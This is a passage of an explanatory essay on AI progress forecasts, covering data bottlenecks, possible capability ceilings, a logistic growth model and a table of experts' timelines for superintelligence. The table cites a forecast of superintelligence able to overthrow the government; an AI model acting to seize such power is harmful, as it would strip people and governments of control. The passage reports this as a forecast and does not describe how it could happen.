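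Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated researchers to solve this problem directly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that limits such as data inefficiency will "melt away" as progress accelerates. People become experts from far less data than a language model reads, so better learning methods are clearly possible. Deployed copies of a model could also pool much more of their experience than human professionals can.

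The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues in response that efficient learning can't help when the data doesn't exist. Both sides are partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, an AI needs a certain number of practice cases to learn a skill, can run only so many at once, and learns from each batch before starting the next.

| Skill | Cases needed | Cases at once | Wait for results | Total time | Total time with a tenth of the cases |
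|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Purchase contracts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Clinical trials | 200 | 50 | 2 years | 8 years | 2 years |

An AI that learns ten times as efficiently saves six years on clinical trials, but increasing that to a hundred times saves no more, because the AI still has to wait for one batch of trials. It could go faster only if it needed no new trials, and its progress would then depend on how much it could infer from existing records.

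Better learning therefore helps most where data is scarce but quick to collect. This includes much professional work, such as most contracts, sales, teaching and management. Better learning helps much less where events are rare or results are slow to arrive. The reply undermines the claim that each field will need years of deployment, but it doesn't support the idea that a system could master every field from inside a data center.

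### Ceilings on ability

Even with enough data, progress could stop for other reasons. Ord distinguishes several ceilings, and some are much closer than others.

| Ceiling | Why progress might stop there | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Existing records leave out much that people know but can't put into words | Simulation, experiments and deployment |
| Algorithms | Even the best neural network may be a poor use of a given amount of computing power | A different kind of learning system |
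| Hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | A new chip technology, or more chips |
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead | Nothing |

The last ceiling is of little use in predicting whether AI will surpass people, because it limits humans too. Even a perfect reasoner would lose a game that starts from a hopeless position, as would any human. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might end far below this ceiling, perhaps because of some limitation in the AI that started it. People sometimes assume that only this ceiling would stop the process, and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing.

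Hardware also seems unlikely to keep AI below human ability forever, since the human brain runs on very little energy. But the shortage of computing power for experiments shows that hardware could still hold one developer back for years.

Algorithms are a more plausible obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* lists problems that might require major changes to current methods, such as confident falsehoods, vulnerability to malicious instructions and poor judgment under uncertainty. All of them have eased with each generation of models, so they may slow progress without stopping it. Data could also limit progress. By one estimate in the paper, developers will run out of new high-quality text later this decade, though simulation and generated data may make up the shortage.

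Even if individual systems stopped near human level, a developer could run millions of them, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests that such a group might outperform any human organization. Groups of people benefit from working in parallel and from having different skills. Copies of one model can certainly work in parallel, but it is unclear how much their skills would differ.

Past trends can't reveal how close a ceiling is. One of Ord's equations for growth toward a ceiling amounts to:

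dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/M)

In the logistic growth model, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), A is capability, k is the growth rate with no ceiling, and M is the ceiling. When capability is at 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 1% below k. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below k, a difference too small to measure in AI progress. The growth rate does not halve until capability reaches half of M. Steady progress up to December 2026 is therefore compatible with a ceiling a few doublings away and with one a million times higher.

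### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, largely because of the results in mathematics, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed with Patel the narrower question of whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that software could improve itself by many factors of ten without more computing power or data. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

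Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of an even more urgent forecast by Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports odds given on November 25 by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of *From AGI to ASI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a panel's more cautious views. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

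| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same explosion before 2029 | 10% to 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
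| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Panel's experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Legg's forecast is less bold than it looks beside the others because *From AGI to ASI* treats AGI as roughly human-level. The paper reserves superintelligence for systems more capable than large organizations of people, and it does not predict how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

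The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they exclude the probability that it doesn't. The panel answered in April and May, before the famous proofs of the fall, and some members would probably choose earlier dates now. Still, the panel's median dates are 17 to 20 years later than Patel's, even though its milestone is easier because AI has to beat only very good professionals, not the best.

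Part of the disagreement will be testable soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Success at unfamiliar games would be good evidence of general learning, and performance on chores would show how far the gains extend to physical tasks.
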